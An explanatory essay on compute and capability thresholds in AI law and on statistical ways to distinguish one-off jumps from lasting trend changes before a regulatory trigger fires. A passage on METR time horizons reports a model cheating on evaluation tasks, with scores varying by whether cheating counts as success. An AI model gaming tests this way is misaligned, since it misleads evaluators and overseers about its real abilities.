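# Setting AI compute and capability thresholds that follow lasting trends and not single jumps

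## What AI thresholds measure and what they set off

AI thresholds are numerical limits in laws and company policies. When an AI model crosses one, extra safety rules apply to the model or to the company that built it. The limit is usually on the amount of computation used to train the model, and sometimes on a score for what the model can do. The European Union, California and New York have written such limits into law since 2024.

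Suppose that the leading developers each train models with about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that one of them then uses 5 × 10^26, ten times the usual amount, on a single model. (These figures are invented.) A regulator has to decide whether the model needs safety testing, whether the developer has become the sort of company that a law is meant to cover, and whether the whole field of AI has started to move faster. The amount of compute used to train the model bears on all three questions, but it is much better evidence on some than on others.

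### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled, as opposed to its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chips running for a week, or 4,400 chips running for twelve weeks. Real training runs need more chips or more time, since chips rarely work at their rated speed.

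10^26 is one order of magnitude, or ten times, above 10^25. Heim and Koessler estimate that reaching 10^26 costs roughly $70 million and reaching 10^25 roughly $7 million, assuming an optimistic 2024 rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

They also estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold every year since 2010. On an ordinary chart, growth like that looks flat at first and then nearly vertical, so researchers plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by ten and growth at a constant rate becomes a straight line. Fourfold annual growth is about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year (the base-ten logarithm of 4). The hypothetical run is one order of magnitude above the trend line, which puts the developer about 1.7 years (1 divided by 0.6), or 20 months, ahead. That is a big lead, but at the old pace the rest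 of the field would reach the same level in under two years.

### Measuring what a model can do

Compute measures an input to a model. Researchers measure the model's capabilities by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a while, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%.

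A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, choosing the values that best fit all the known results. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. Models from different years can then be compared on one scale even if they took different tests, provided that other models' results link those tests. A higher score means a more capable model, but the units are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call one model "10% more capable" than another on this basis.

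METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may take more or less time than that, and it may still fail at shorter tasks.

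Both measures require a working model to test, but developers can estimate training compute before the run begins, which is a major reason legislators chose it.

### The legal thresholds

The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold of the three. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, consolidated to July 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and classifies it as a model with "systemic risk". The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, whatever its compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* text, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the classification remains if the argument fails.

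*Article 55*, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, then requires the model's provider to evaluate it (including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them dates from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may also reach models that a company never releases.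 The Commission can amend the threshold, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that it had not committed to doing so, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation, uses compute mainly to define a category of company. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. A "large frontier developer" also had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within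 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments, and report regularly to the state on risks from models they use internally. Only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page. After an amendment this year, it closely resembles the Californian law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million revenue threshold for large developers as in California. The amendment replaced New York's original compute-based definition of large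 developers with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offense and $3 million for each later one. The amending bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), allows 72 hours to report a critical incident, less time than California gives. It also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement.

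SB 53 adds the compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, and the New York bill has the same wording. A model can therefore cross 10^26 through a series of additions, without any single large run. The EU also counts fine-tuning, along with the generation of synthetic training data. In contrast, Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, partly because fine-tuning at the time usually added only about 1% to the total.

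### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude measure of danger, but the argument for using it does not depend on its being a good one. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (the error in its predictions), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk, but each of these relationships is loose. For example, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Even so, a regulator who watched only compute would have had no warning of the change in the test score.

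Heim and Koessler see mostly practical advantages in measuring compute. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing how the model works. It tracks cost, so a high threshold excludes small companies and university labs. It is also hard to manipulate, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model, while a developer could lower its score on a particular benchmark without giving up much real ability. They conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger notification, testing and perhaps some precautions that can later be dropped, and the test results should determine which lasting safeguards the model needs.

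*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece in Transformer, argues that without some filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that nobody expects to be dangerous, which would burden startups most. That argument holds only if the filter catches nearly all the models that matter, which is hard to ensure.

In a post written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that the link between compute and capability has been weakening, partly because some kinds of training add far more capability per operation than others. OpenAI's o1-high, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, scored 77% on a set of hard science questions where GPT-4o scored 48%. Epoch's best guess is that o1-high was built on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as the original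 pre-training, but OpenAI has not published either detail.

The usual count also leaves out some of the compute developers use. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one, and the count for the small model typically omits the compute used to train the large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities on 3% of the compute. Developers also now add a good deal of capability after training. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, gives a model tools and access to files that make it a much better programmer without any further training.

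Epoch's objections are a serious problem for anyone who treats a low compute figure as a sign of safety. They are less of a problem for using compute to identify frontier models, because Epoch acknowledges that frontier capabilities will probably keep appearing where developers use the most compute. The objections are stronger against using compute to measure the field's pace. If developers shift spending from pre-training to reasoning training, measured compute could level off while capabilities accelerate.

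### Three uses of a trigger

The simplest use of a threshold is to impose duties on one model, as the EU Act does. This requires a level trigger, a rule that takes effect when the model's compute or score passes a set value. There is no reason to wait for later models to match the jump, because a model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack is just as dangerous if no other model can. In the hypothetical case, the jump makes no legal difference in Europe because models at 5 × 10^25 FLOP were already over the EU threshold.

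In California it does make a difference, because 5 × 10^26 is over the threshold and 5 × 10^25 is not, and the threshold decides which developers the law covers. One run is enough, and the duties can begin before it finishes. On a literal reading, a company that "has trained" one such model remains a frontier developer even if it never trains another. The burden on a company that has stopped is modest, since most of the duties concern models it deploys or uses. One company's run doesn't change its competitors' status, though it would if the threshold moved with the largest run.

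The remaining use is to slow or pause development across the field. None of the three laws' compute thresholds does this, and the nearest existing examples are in companies' own policies. The idea has become more plausible, however, since Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow down (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Slowing every developer requires evidence about the whole field, which suggests using a trend trigger, a rule that takes effect when the pace of change across several models passes a set value.

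A single jump can badly distort the results of such a rule. If the usual run was 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP a year ago and the largest is now 5 × 10^26, the record has grown fortyfold in a year instead of the usual fourfold. A trigger set at tenfold growth, for example, would fire, and companies that had changed nothing would have to stop work. If everyone else continues at the old pace, no run will beat the record for about 20 months, and the same calculation will show no growth.

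## How to tell a one-off jump from a change of trend

It is better to fit a line through a longer series of runs than to compare yearly records. Analysts can then measure how far the new run lies above the line and see where later runs fall, though those later runs may take a year or more to arrive.

### Measuring a jump in months

The analyst first takes the base-ten logarithm of each run's compute, y, and fits the line y = a + bt, where t is the date in years, a is the starting level and b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year. The usual method, least squares, picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. The analyst should leave the new run out of this fit, because including it would pull the line up toward that run and make it look less unusual than it is.

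The gap between the new run and the line is its residual:

r = y_new − (a + b × t_new)

Dividing the residual by the growth rate converts it into time, so the run is 12r/b months ahead of the old trend.

In another invented series, the compute of the largest runs grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The trend line predicts a run of 10^26 FLOP today, but a developer announces one of 5 × 10^26. The logarithms are 26.0 and 26.7, so the residual is 0.7 and the run is 12 months ahead of the trend. With the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler estimate, the same residual would put the run 14 months ahead, so the lead depends on the slope of the line as well as the size of the run.

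AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), a study of past technologies, measured jumps in much the same way, but in years. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and was rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention has now raised it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

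The researchers examined 38 trends, from ship sizes to superconductors, and found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress in 20 of them. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century's progress that the researchers also judged to be clear departures from an established trend. They chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

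In some of the study's cases, the rate of progress also changed after the jump. Airspeed records rose by 16 mph a year until 1956, when they jumped by the equivalent of 19 years of progress at that rate, and by 129 mph a year afterwards. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a 140-year jump in 1987, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The airspeed jump was modest by the study's standards, but records rose about eight times as fast after it.

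The shape assumed for the old trend can affect the result more than any other part of the calculation. Researchers find eleven jumps of more than ten years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships if they treat past growth as linear or exponential, but none if they fit a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

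### Three ways the series can continue

A residual of 0.7 shows that a run is unusually large, but not how large later runs will be. After a one-off jump, later runs return to the old trend line. After a level shift, they stay above the old line but grow at the same pace as before. After a slope change, they grow at a faster pace, and that pace lasts.

The table continues the invented series in each of these ways, in base-ten logarithms of FLOP. In the slope-change case, the pace doubles to 1.4 orders of magnitude a year, starting a year before the large run.

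| Date | Old trend | One-off jump | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year before | 25.3 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Day of the jump | 26.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 6 months after | 26.35 | 26.35 | 27.05 | 27.4 |
| 1 year after | 26.7 | 26.7 | 27.4 | 28.1 |
| 2 years after | 27.4 | 27.4 | 28.1 | 29.5 |

The last three columns are identical on the day of the jump, so no statistical method can tell them apart at that point. Doing so requires other evidence, such as how many chips the other developers have ordered.

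Measurement error determines how soon the columns can be told apart. Outsiders usually have to estimate training compute, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) expected most of their estimates in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* to be right to within a factor of about two, or 0.3 on the logarithmic scale. If every reading may be off by 0.3 in either direction, two predictions are safely distinct once they differ by more than 0.6. The one-off jump differs from the other two by at least 0.7 as soon as ordinary runs resume, so the next comparable run should be enough to identify it. The level shift and the slope change diverge by 0.7 a year, so they take about ten months to differ by 0.6.

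That calculation is optimistic because it treats the size of the jump as known, but the large run's own figure may also be off by 0.3. In the worst case, the gap needed to tell a level shift from a slope change doubles to 1.2, which takes about 21 months to develop. A later run 0.2 above the old line could also fit either a one-off jump or a small level shift. Real runs scatter around their trend even when the measurements are perfect. Developers also release small models all the time, so someone has to decide which runs are comparable.

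The same logic applies to capability scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, seemed ahead of trend on programming tasks, most likely because of a fluke or an unusually large training run. He proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend.

### Why charts of records mislead

Many charts of AI progress show only the runs or models that set a record, so they go flat after a one-off jump. In the invented series, the record stays at 26.7 for a year, until ordinary runs catch up.

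In the late 2010s, DeepMind used unusually large amounts of compute to train its Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues recount that an OpenAI analysis of 15 systems had found compute doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. A later analyst added seven newer systems and argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

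Sevilla and colleagues explained both results by splitting the data. They gave each of 123 notable systems a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the logarithm of its compute was above or below the average for systems published around the same time. From 2016 on, they put systems scoring above 0.76 in a separate large-scale group. Compute for the remaining systems doubled roughly every six months both before and after 2016. Compute for the large-scale systems started two to three orders of magnitude higher and doubled about every ten months. On this reading, a few rich companies had made a level shift while everyone else stayed on the earlier trend.

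The weak point is how the researchers separated the two groups. They picked out the outliers by eye and then chose a cutoff that reproduced their choice. They acknowledge this and say that other readings are possible. The decision to have two groups matters a good deal, but the exact cutoff does not matter much, since lowering it from 0.76 to 0.54 changed the doubling time of the large-scale group only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

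The two Go systems also affect the trend in compute records. From 2016 to 2022, the record doubled every 7.5 months if they are excluded. If they are included, the doubling time is 8.5 months in the study's table but a year in its text. Excluding them increased the number of records from seven to nine, presumably because later, smaller systems then counted as records. Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting trends to records because outliers tend to dominate the records.

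### Fitting a line with a bend

Once there are enough later results, an analyst can look for a slope change by fitting two straight pieces that meet at a breakpoint, τ:

y = a + b₁t, for dates up to τ

y = a + b₁t + (b₂ − b₁)(t − τ), for dates after τ

Here b₁ is the earlier pace, b₂ is the later pace, and the slope ratio is b₂/b₁. A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. Anthropic computes such a ratio for its own models. A program can choose the breakpoint by trying thousands of dates, fitting the best two pieces for each, and keeping the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

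Two pieces always fit at least as well as one, since a straight line is just the case where b₁ and b₂ are equal. To see whether the bend is worth having, analysts use scores that penalize extra parameters. Two common ones, leaving out constants, are

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln(n)

where n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and k is the number of fitted quantities, which is two for a straight line and four for a line with a bend. Lower scores are better.

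The invented series shows how this method can go wrong. Sampled once a year, with the last sample on the day of the jump, the series has four points, and a line with a bend passes through all of them exactly. The slope ratio is 2 if the bend came a year before the jump and 3 if it came six months before, and both fit equally well. The results are also the same whichever of the three continuations follows. Analysts often exclude breakpoints near either end of a series, which avoids some of these spurious bends.

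With one more annual point, the fit gives a ratio of exactly 2 for the slope change, which is correct. But it gives about 1.5 for the level shift, even though the pace is the same before and after the jump. The two fitted pieces have to meet, so the fit can only reach the higher level with a steeper slope. A trend trigger set at 1.4 would fire in both cases. Fitting two separate lines fixes this, but it adds a parameter and so requires more data.

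### Whether AI progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applied the two-piece method to the ECI frontier, the highest score any model had reached by each date. It covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new high. The best of 5,000 candidate breakpoints was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards. The slope ratio was 1.85, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration.

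Epoch fitted a straight line and a line with a bend to the frontier data. The line with a bend had a lower AIC (43.6 versus 48.8) and a lower BIC (47.0 versus 50.4), which favor it by factors of about 13.5 and 5.7. It also had the lower AIC in about 90% of Epoch's 2,000 random resamples of the data, and the lower BIC in about 80%. This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but the 90% interval for the slope ratio, 1.3 to 3.1, is too wide to show clearly by how much.

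Epoch connects the acceleration with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. But Epoch's 90% interval for the breakpoint ends in August 2024, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model that September. A likely explanation is that reasoning models caused a one-time jump in scores as well as faster progress. A trend line that can change slope but not jump has to steepen early to reach the new level in time.

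Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by how well they predict results not used to fit them. The analysts fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error over the next six months, added one more result, and repeated. On three of four measures of capability (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests), two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast, so the data show both a jump in level and a change in slope.

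Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the two trend lines rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The ratio, calculated before rounding, is about 2.2, but it is not directly comparable with the earlier 1.85 because the newer analysis leaves out models from before 2023.

The September data also show how the change unfolded release by release. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scored 136.6, which was 4 points above the line for non-reasoning models. That put it seven to eight months ahead of the line, but still inside the range where Epoch would expect 90% of new non-reasoning records to fall. In December, o1 scored 142.7, which was 8.4 points above the line, or about 16 months ahead, and well outside the range. At that point, o1 could still have been a one-off jump.

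Later models ruled out both a one-off jump and a level shift. GPT-5 was 11.6 points above an extension of the old line in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 was 18.7 points above it in June 2026. The gap would have closed after a one-off jump and stayed near 8 points after a level shift. This comparison uses some hindsight, because Epoch fitted the old line to models released up to February 2025. An analyst in December 2024 would have had fewer models to fit and a less certain line.

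### What blurs the reading

The most basic problem is the small number of data points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, tested a breakpoint detector on simulated data, where the true pace is known. With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling of the pace within two to three months if every model sped up. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. When the simulated pace had not changed, the detector falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series.

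A false-alarm rate of 38% is far too high for a rule that would stop work across an industry. Ho and colleagues recommend their method only for flagging possible accelerations for closer study. The method may also miss a real acceleration. In real data, they found a slope ratio of 1.95 with a break in April 2024, just below their detection threshold of 2. A legal trigger with the same threshold would not have fired, although Epoch's later work suggests that the acceleration was real.

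Whether a trend appears to have changed also depends on the choice of tests. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's April report, an index built from a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, shows no acceleration, and a single straight line fits it best. The tasks give a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not trained for. WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysts might have missed a change in trend. The three measures that did accelerate are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results. The evidence for a speed-up is much stronger for those subjects than for AI capabilities in general.

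Analysts can get different estimates of acceleration even from the same measure. For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the doubling time shortened from seven months to four, a 75% acceleration.

A deeper objection to slope ratios for capability scores is that the statistical model sets the spacing between scores. *General capability*, a forum essay, compares the ECI to IQ, on which the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. A different model could keep every AI system in the same order but stretch the top of the scale, and a straight line would then bend upward. Compute does not have this problem, because a tenfold increase is the same ratio anywhere on the scale. The objection does not make the 2024 result meaningless, especially since time horizons,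 which have natural units, also accelerated. But it is a good reason not to treat a slope ratio of 1.85 as a physical quantity.

Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to five and a half months of progress at the current pace. Measurement error could easily explain the whole lead of a model that scores three months ahead of trend.

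The scores also change after publication, because Epoch estimates all of them together and new results can alter old ones. In its December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2, released a few weeks later, scored 152.0. By September 2026, their scores were 153.1 and 153.3. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on when the analyst downloaded the data. A rule that relies on such scores would have to specify which version of the data to use.

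Sometimes the uncertainty comes from a scoring decision. In June 2026, METR gave three values for the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The values differ in how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes instead of failures raises the estimate.

The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Todd gives a horizon of about 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months before GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, it is slightly behind the older model and there is no jump to explain. A horizon of 270 hours would put it a year ahead of trend, but Todd notes that the longest task in METR's test takes only 30 hours, so any figure that large is an extrapolation.

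## Requiring a change to last before the trigger fires

If a trend trigger responds to a single reading, one unusual run or one scoring decision like METR's can set it off. A persistence rule holds the trigger back until the change has lasted for a stated time or recurred a stated number of times. This reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, which is the time between a real change and the trigger firing.

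### Kinds of persistence rule

Suppose a regulator calculates the slope ratio every quarter and the trigger is 1.5 (these figures are invented). While the pace of AI stays the same, the readings stay near 1.

One option is a moving average, which replaces each reading with the mean of the latest few. If the trigger is set at 1.5 and the last three readings are 1, 1 and 2.2, the average is 1.4 and the trigger doesn't fire. Averaging three readings also cuts the typical random error by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 3) if the errors are independent. A big enough outlier can still fire the trigger, since 1, 1 and 3 average 1.67. The median, or middle value, would stay at 1 in both cases. A moving average reacts sooner to large changes than to small ones. If the ratio rises from 1 to 2 and stays there, the average passes 1.5 at the second high reading, but if it rises only to 1.6,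 the average doesn't pass 1.5 until the third.

The regulator could instead require three readings in a row above 1.5. No single reading can then set off the trigger, however extreme. But one low reading resets the count. If the pace really has doubled but errors produce readings of 2, 2, 1.4, 2, 2 and 2, the trigger fires only at the sixth reading, 15 months after the first. A company might also be able to break the sequence deliberately by holding back a strong model until the next quarter.

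Requiring three readings out of any four is less strict. With the same six readings, the trigger fires at the fourth, after nine months. But this rule causes more false alarms, because three flukes in a year are more likely than three in a row.

A regulator can also require a minimum number of developers to be above the line at the same time. This filters out an exceptional run by one company, and it adds no delay if the developers release models at about the same time. It fails when only one company has really sped up, for example because it has automated much of its research and its competitors have not. That may be one of the cases regulators care about most.

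Finally, a rule can set a lower level for ending restrictions than for starting them. If restrictions start at a ratio of 1.5 and end at 1.2, a ratio that moves between 1.4 and 1.6 triggers them once and they stay on. With a single level of 1.5, they could start and stop every quarter. But a false alarm can still trigger restrictions under separate levels, and those restrictions will last longer.

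When the restrictions end also depends on how the regulator defines the earlier pace. If it comes from a rolling period, such as the two years before the current one, the faster pace eventually becomes the baseline. The ratio then falls back to 1 and the restrictions end, even though the field is moving just as fast. A fixed baseline keeps the ratio above 1 for as long as the faster pace continues.

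### False alarms against delay

Suppose each quarterly reading has a 10% chance of being above the line when nothing has changed. If the readings are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The third reading comes six months after the first. If the measured quantity doubles every four months, as some recent estimates suggest for METR's time horizons, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, over those six months.

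The 0.1% applies to one set of three readings. A regulator who checks every quarter for ten years has about a 3% chance of at least one false alarm with this rule, compared with more than 98% with a rule that fires on any single reading. The error rate may also be higher than 10%. At the 38% rate of Ho and colleagues' breakpoint detector, three errors in a row would occur 5.5% of the time.

Six months is also the shortest delay, because it assumes every reading after a real change is above the line. If each reading has only an 80% chance of being above it, a rule that needs three in a row takes 4.8 readings on average, compared with 1.25 for a rule that needs one. The table shows the average extra wait compared with the single-reading rule, and how much a quantity that doubles every four months grows during that wait.

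| Rule | False-alarm chance at one check | Average extra wait | Growth during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 10% | None | None |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 3.9 months | 2.0-fold |
| Two in a row | 1% | 4.7 months | 2.3-fold |
| Three of four | 0.4% | 8.1 months | 4.1-fold |
| Three in a row | 0.1% | 10.5 months | 6.2-fold |

Requiring three in a row instead of two lowers the false alarm rate by less than one percentage point and delays the trigger by nearly six more months. Whether the longer delay is worth it depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

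The growth figures overstate the harm from a late trigger, since the quantity would have grown anyway at the old pace. If the doubling time has shortened from seven months to four, the quantity grows 2.8-fold in six months, compared with 1.8-fold at the old pace. A six-month delay therefore leaves the field about four and a half months ahead of where the old pace would have put it. The full 2.8-fold growth does matter for the danger from a particular model, but a level trigger should address that danger.

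Requiring several developers to be above the line looks much better than waiting in this kind of calculation. With five developers and the same error rates, the chance that at least three are above the line in one quarter is 0.9% if nothing has changed and 94% if all five have sped up, but only about 4% if just one has. The calculation assumes that the developers' readings are independent and that all five release a comparable model every quarter.

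### Readings that share models or tests

In practice, the readings often share data. Suppose that, in the invented series with fivefold annual growth and one large run, a trigger fires when the compute record has grown more than tenfold over the past year for three quarters in a row. On the day of the large run, the record is 25 times what it was a year earlier. The ratio is 17 three months later and 11 after six months. The trigger fires, although all three readings come from a single run and every other developer has stayed on the old trend.

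Measuring growth one quarter at a time would confine the jump to one reading. But normal growth in a quarter is only about 0.18 orders of magnitude, which is too small to measure reliably given the error in outside estimates of compute. It would be better to count a reading toward the three only if a new, comparable model supports it. The ordinary run six months after the jump is back on the old trend line, so it would not count.

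Readings from new models are not fully independent if the models take the same tests. If developers start training heavily for one type of question, or a test counts some forms of cheating as success, the scores of many models can rise together and stay high in later quarters. Requiring several developers to be above the line does not help much, because the same flaw affects them all. Adding more indexes may not help either if they all rely on programming and mathematics, like the three on which Epoch AI found an acceleration.

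Suppose the first reading still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but after one wrong reading the next has a 70% chance of being wrong too. The chance of a false alarm from three wrong readings in a row is then 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 4.9%. That is nearly 50 times the 0.1% chance with independent readings, and the regulator still waits at least six months.

For the same reason, checking more often is not an easy way to shorten the wait. Three monthly readings span only two months, but if no major model comes out in that time, the second and third readings add almost no new evidence. The number of new models and the variety of tests matter more than the number of readings.

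### Persistence rules in EU platform law

Two EU laws on large online platforms use the same threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, but they differ greatly in how long a platform must stay above it. The *Digital Markets Act* (2022) regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose services are an important way for businesses to reach their customers. One condition is that the company has, or will foreseeably soon have, an "entrenched and durable position". The Act presumes this if the service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years.

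The company must also have had either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. It must offer the same service in at least three member states.

Under the Act, the user figure is also an average over "the largest part of the financial year", which lets a company leave out an unforeseen one-month peak or drop. Events that recur every year, such as annual sales, do not count as outliers.

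The main duties begin nearly four years after the start of a company's first qualifying year. After three qualifying years, the company has up to two months to notify the European Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it, and the duties begin six months after designation. The Commission can designate a company sooner, even if it misses the numerical thresholds, if an investigation shows that it meets the underlying conditions. The Commission reviews each designation at least every three years, and the company's duties continue during the review.

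The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers the risks that very large platforms and search engines pose to society, responds much faster. Under Article 24, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, services must publish their average monthly users over the past six months and update the figure at least every six months. The Commission designates those that reach 45 million. A designated service then has four months to comply, according to the Commission's *DSA* page.

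The threshold for leaving is also 45 million, but the service has to stay below it for "an uninterrupted period of one year", according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. This is useful for services near the threshold, such as the gaming platform Roblox. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that the Commission designated Roblox in August 2026 on an estimated average of 46.6 million users. A fall of 4% would take Roblox below the threshold, but its duties would continue for at least another year.

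The two laws treat fast-growing services very differently. Shein, a fashion retailer, opened its EU site to other sellers in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly users in February 2024. The Commission designated it under the DSA two months later, according to *The application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (European Commission, 2025). If Shein's financial years follow the calendar, its marketplace could not have met the three-year test before the end of 2025.

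The same report counts 25 designations and one termination, and concludes that the DSA threshold is well calibrated. The Commission is assessing a law that it enforces, but the early cases do support its claim that a six-month average can catch new services quickly. The report leaves open whether generative AI will require changes, a question the Commission is due to consider by November 2027.

### How long the DSA took to reach ChatGPT

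The same law was slower to apply to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its search function averaged 11.2 million monthly EU users in the report dated 31 October 2024. The average for the six months to March 2025 was 41.3 million, still below the threshold, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. If growth was steady, March alone would have had about 70 to 80 million users. The average was lower because it included months from the previous autumn.

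In October 2025, OpenAI published a new average of 120.4 million monthly users, Agence Europe reported in *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. ChatGPT search had gone from just under the threshold to nearly three times it between two reports.

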